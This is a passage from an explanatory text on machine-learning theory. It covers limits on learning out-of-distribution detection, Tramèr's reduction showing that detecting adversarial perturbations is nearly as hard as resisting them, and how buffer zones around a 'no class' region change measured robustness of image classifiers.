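They prove that this is impossible if the two distributions may overlap. Suppose 10% of a zoo's ordinary pictures are blank frames labelled "panda", and a share α of all inputs are unfamiliar, all of them blank frames. Answering "panda" to every blank frame is wrong for a share α of all inputs, while refusing is wrong for 0.1 × (1 − α). Refusing is better once α exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, but the training data contain no information about α.

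Keeping the distributions apart does not guarantee that detection is learnable either. Fang and colleagues prove that, for fully connected networks, detection is learnable across all non-overlapping pairs of distributions only if the input space is finite. CIFAR's input space is finite, but this helps only in principle. A learner could refuse every image it had not seen in training, but to guarantee few refusals under every distribution, it would need a training set comparable in size to the 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images.

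A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar limits when a detector only has to rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. It concludes that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. The theoretical results are more favourable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from the training images in both content and style.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that a learner can avoid accepting any unfamiliar input if every such input is more than a known distance τ from all ordinary ones. The learner answers when an input is within τ of at least one training example and refuses otherwise. Its refusals on ordinary inputs become rare as the training data grow.

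If the ordinary data lie in a region of limited diameter, Garov and Chaudhuri can also say in advance how many examples are enough. That number may be enormous, since covering a 20-dimensional ball of radius 5τ takes at least 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴, balls of radius τ. The gap also does not protect against small attacks, because an attacker who moves a training photograph by less than τ leaves it in the region where the learner answers.

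### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

Tramèr proves that a detector robust at budget r can be turned into a classifier that never refuses and is robust at budget r/2. Given a possibly altered input x′, the new classifier runs the detector and returns any class it gives. If the detector refuses, the classifier searches within r/2 of x′ for an input the detector does not refuse and returns the class the detector gives there.

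The search always succeeds if the detector is robust at the original x, because x is within r/2 of x′ and the detector answers at x. Any other input the search finds is at most r/2 + r/2 = r from x, so the detector must give it the class y. In the interval example, the detector that refuses everything between the intervals was robust up to a budget of 2. At the refused input 0.4, a search within a distance of 1 finds inputs from 1 to 1.4 and none in the left interval, so the new classifier answers 1.

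The converse also holds. A classifier robust at r/2 can be turned into a detector for attacks of size r by refusing any input whose answer changes somewhere within r/2 of it. Suppose an attack of size r moves x, which has class y, to x′, and the detector does not refuse x′. The midpoint between them is within r/2 of x, so the classifier assigns it y. The midpoint is also within r/2 of x′, where the answer does not change, so the classifier assigns y to x′ too. But the detector also refuses unaltered inputs close to a boundary, so its accuracy on unaltered inputs falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

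Both constructions require a search that is intractable for neural networks, but neither needs extra training data. Tramèr argues that nobody knows how to gain robustness from extra computation alone. A claim about detection at budget r should therefore be about as surprising as the same claim about classification at r/2.

By this standard, 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at a 2-norm budget of 2.9, while the best known classifier reached 30% at half that budget. Another had strong reported results on MNIST at a budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often just substitute the other digit. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, not ones designed to defeat them.

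Certified results, which are proven, fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had 39% certified accuracy against perturbations of up to 4 grey levels per pixel, and a detector had 37% against perturbations of up to 8.

The reduction applies to altered versions of ordinary inputs. It does not imply that static far from the data is hard to refuse, but a classifier that learns to refuse such static may be no better at resisting small perturbations.

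### Where "no class" begins

If inputs may have no class, we no longer have to decide which class an input in the gap has, but we must decide where the classes end. Suppose the labels in the interval example extend a distance e beyond the data and the remaining inputs are nonrelevant in Petersen and Zech's sense, so the classifier cannot make an error on them. As before, the classifier switches class at 0.8 and the budget is 0.5.

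If e = 0.3, class 1 begins at 0.7, so the classifier is wrong between 0.7 and 0.8. An attacker can reach that interval from any x below 1.3, and the error-region risk is 0.15. If e = 0.1, class 1 begins at 0.9, the classifier makes no mistakes on labelled inputs, and the risk is 0. At e = 0.2, an arbitrarily small change in e moves the risk from 0 to 0.15.

A theorem in Petersen and Zech's textbook has the same dependence. It guarantees an adversarial example at x if, among other conditions, the classifier's boundary is closer to x than any input of another class, including the nonrelevant class. At x = 1, the boundary is 0.2 away. The nonrelevant class is 0.3 away in the first case and 0.1 away in the second, so the condition holds only in the first case. Declaring more inputs meaningless can therefore make a classifier look more robust even though the classifier hasn't changed.

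A natural reply is to add a buffer zone between the inputs that clearly have a class and those that clearly have none, where either the class or a refusal is acceptable. Suppose the budget is still 0.5 and a classifier answers 1 from t upwards, 0 from −t downwards and ⊥ in between. Under an exact rule, it must refuse everything between −0.8 and 0.8 and answer everywhere else. Under the buffer rule, it must refuse between −0.7 and 0.7, must answer beyond ±0.9, and may do either in the two strips between.

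| Classifier's t | Risk under the exact rule | Risk with a buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Under the exact rule, only t = 0.8 gives a risk of 0, while with the buffer any t from 0.7 to 0.9 does. The risk still jumps at the buffer's edges, but those edges are easier to choose than a single boundary. For the panda that fades into static, people only need to pick one step where it is still plainly visible and another where it has plainly gone, not the exact step at which it disappears.

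The buffer must be narrow enough that the risk still counts the failures it is meant to measure. If the buffer covered everything within 0.5 of the interval data, a classifier could refuse every altered input and have a risk of 0. With a similarly wide buffer for photographs, an attacker could stop a camera from recognising a panda by adding faint noise, and the classifier would still count as robust.

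A fixed distance cannot prevent this for photographs. After attacks that changed pixel values by up to 8 grey levels, raters in Bartoldson and colleagues' study could no longer reliably identify the original class of some images. A buffer should include those images but exclude others that remain plainly recognisable after attacks of the same size, so its edges have to depend on what people see in each image.
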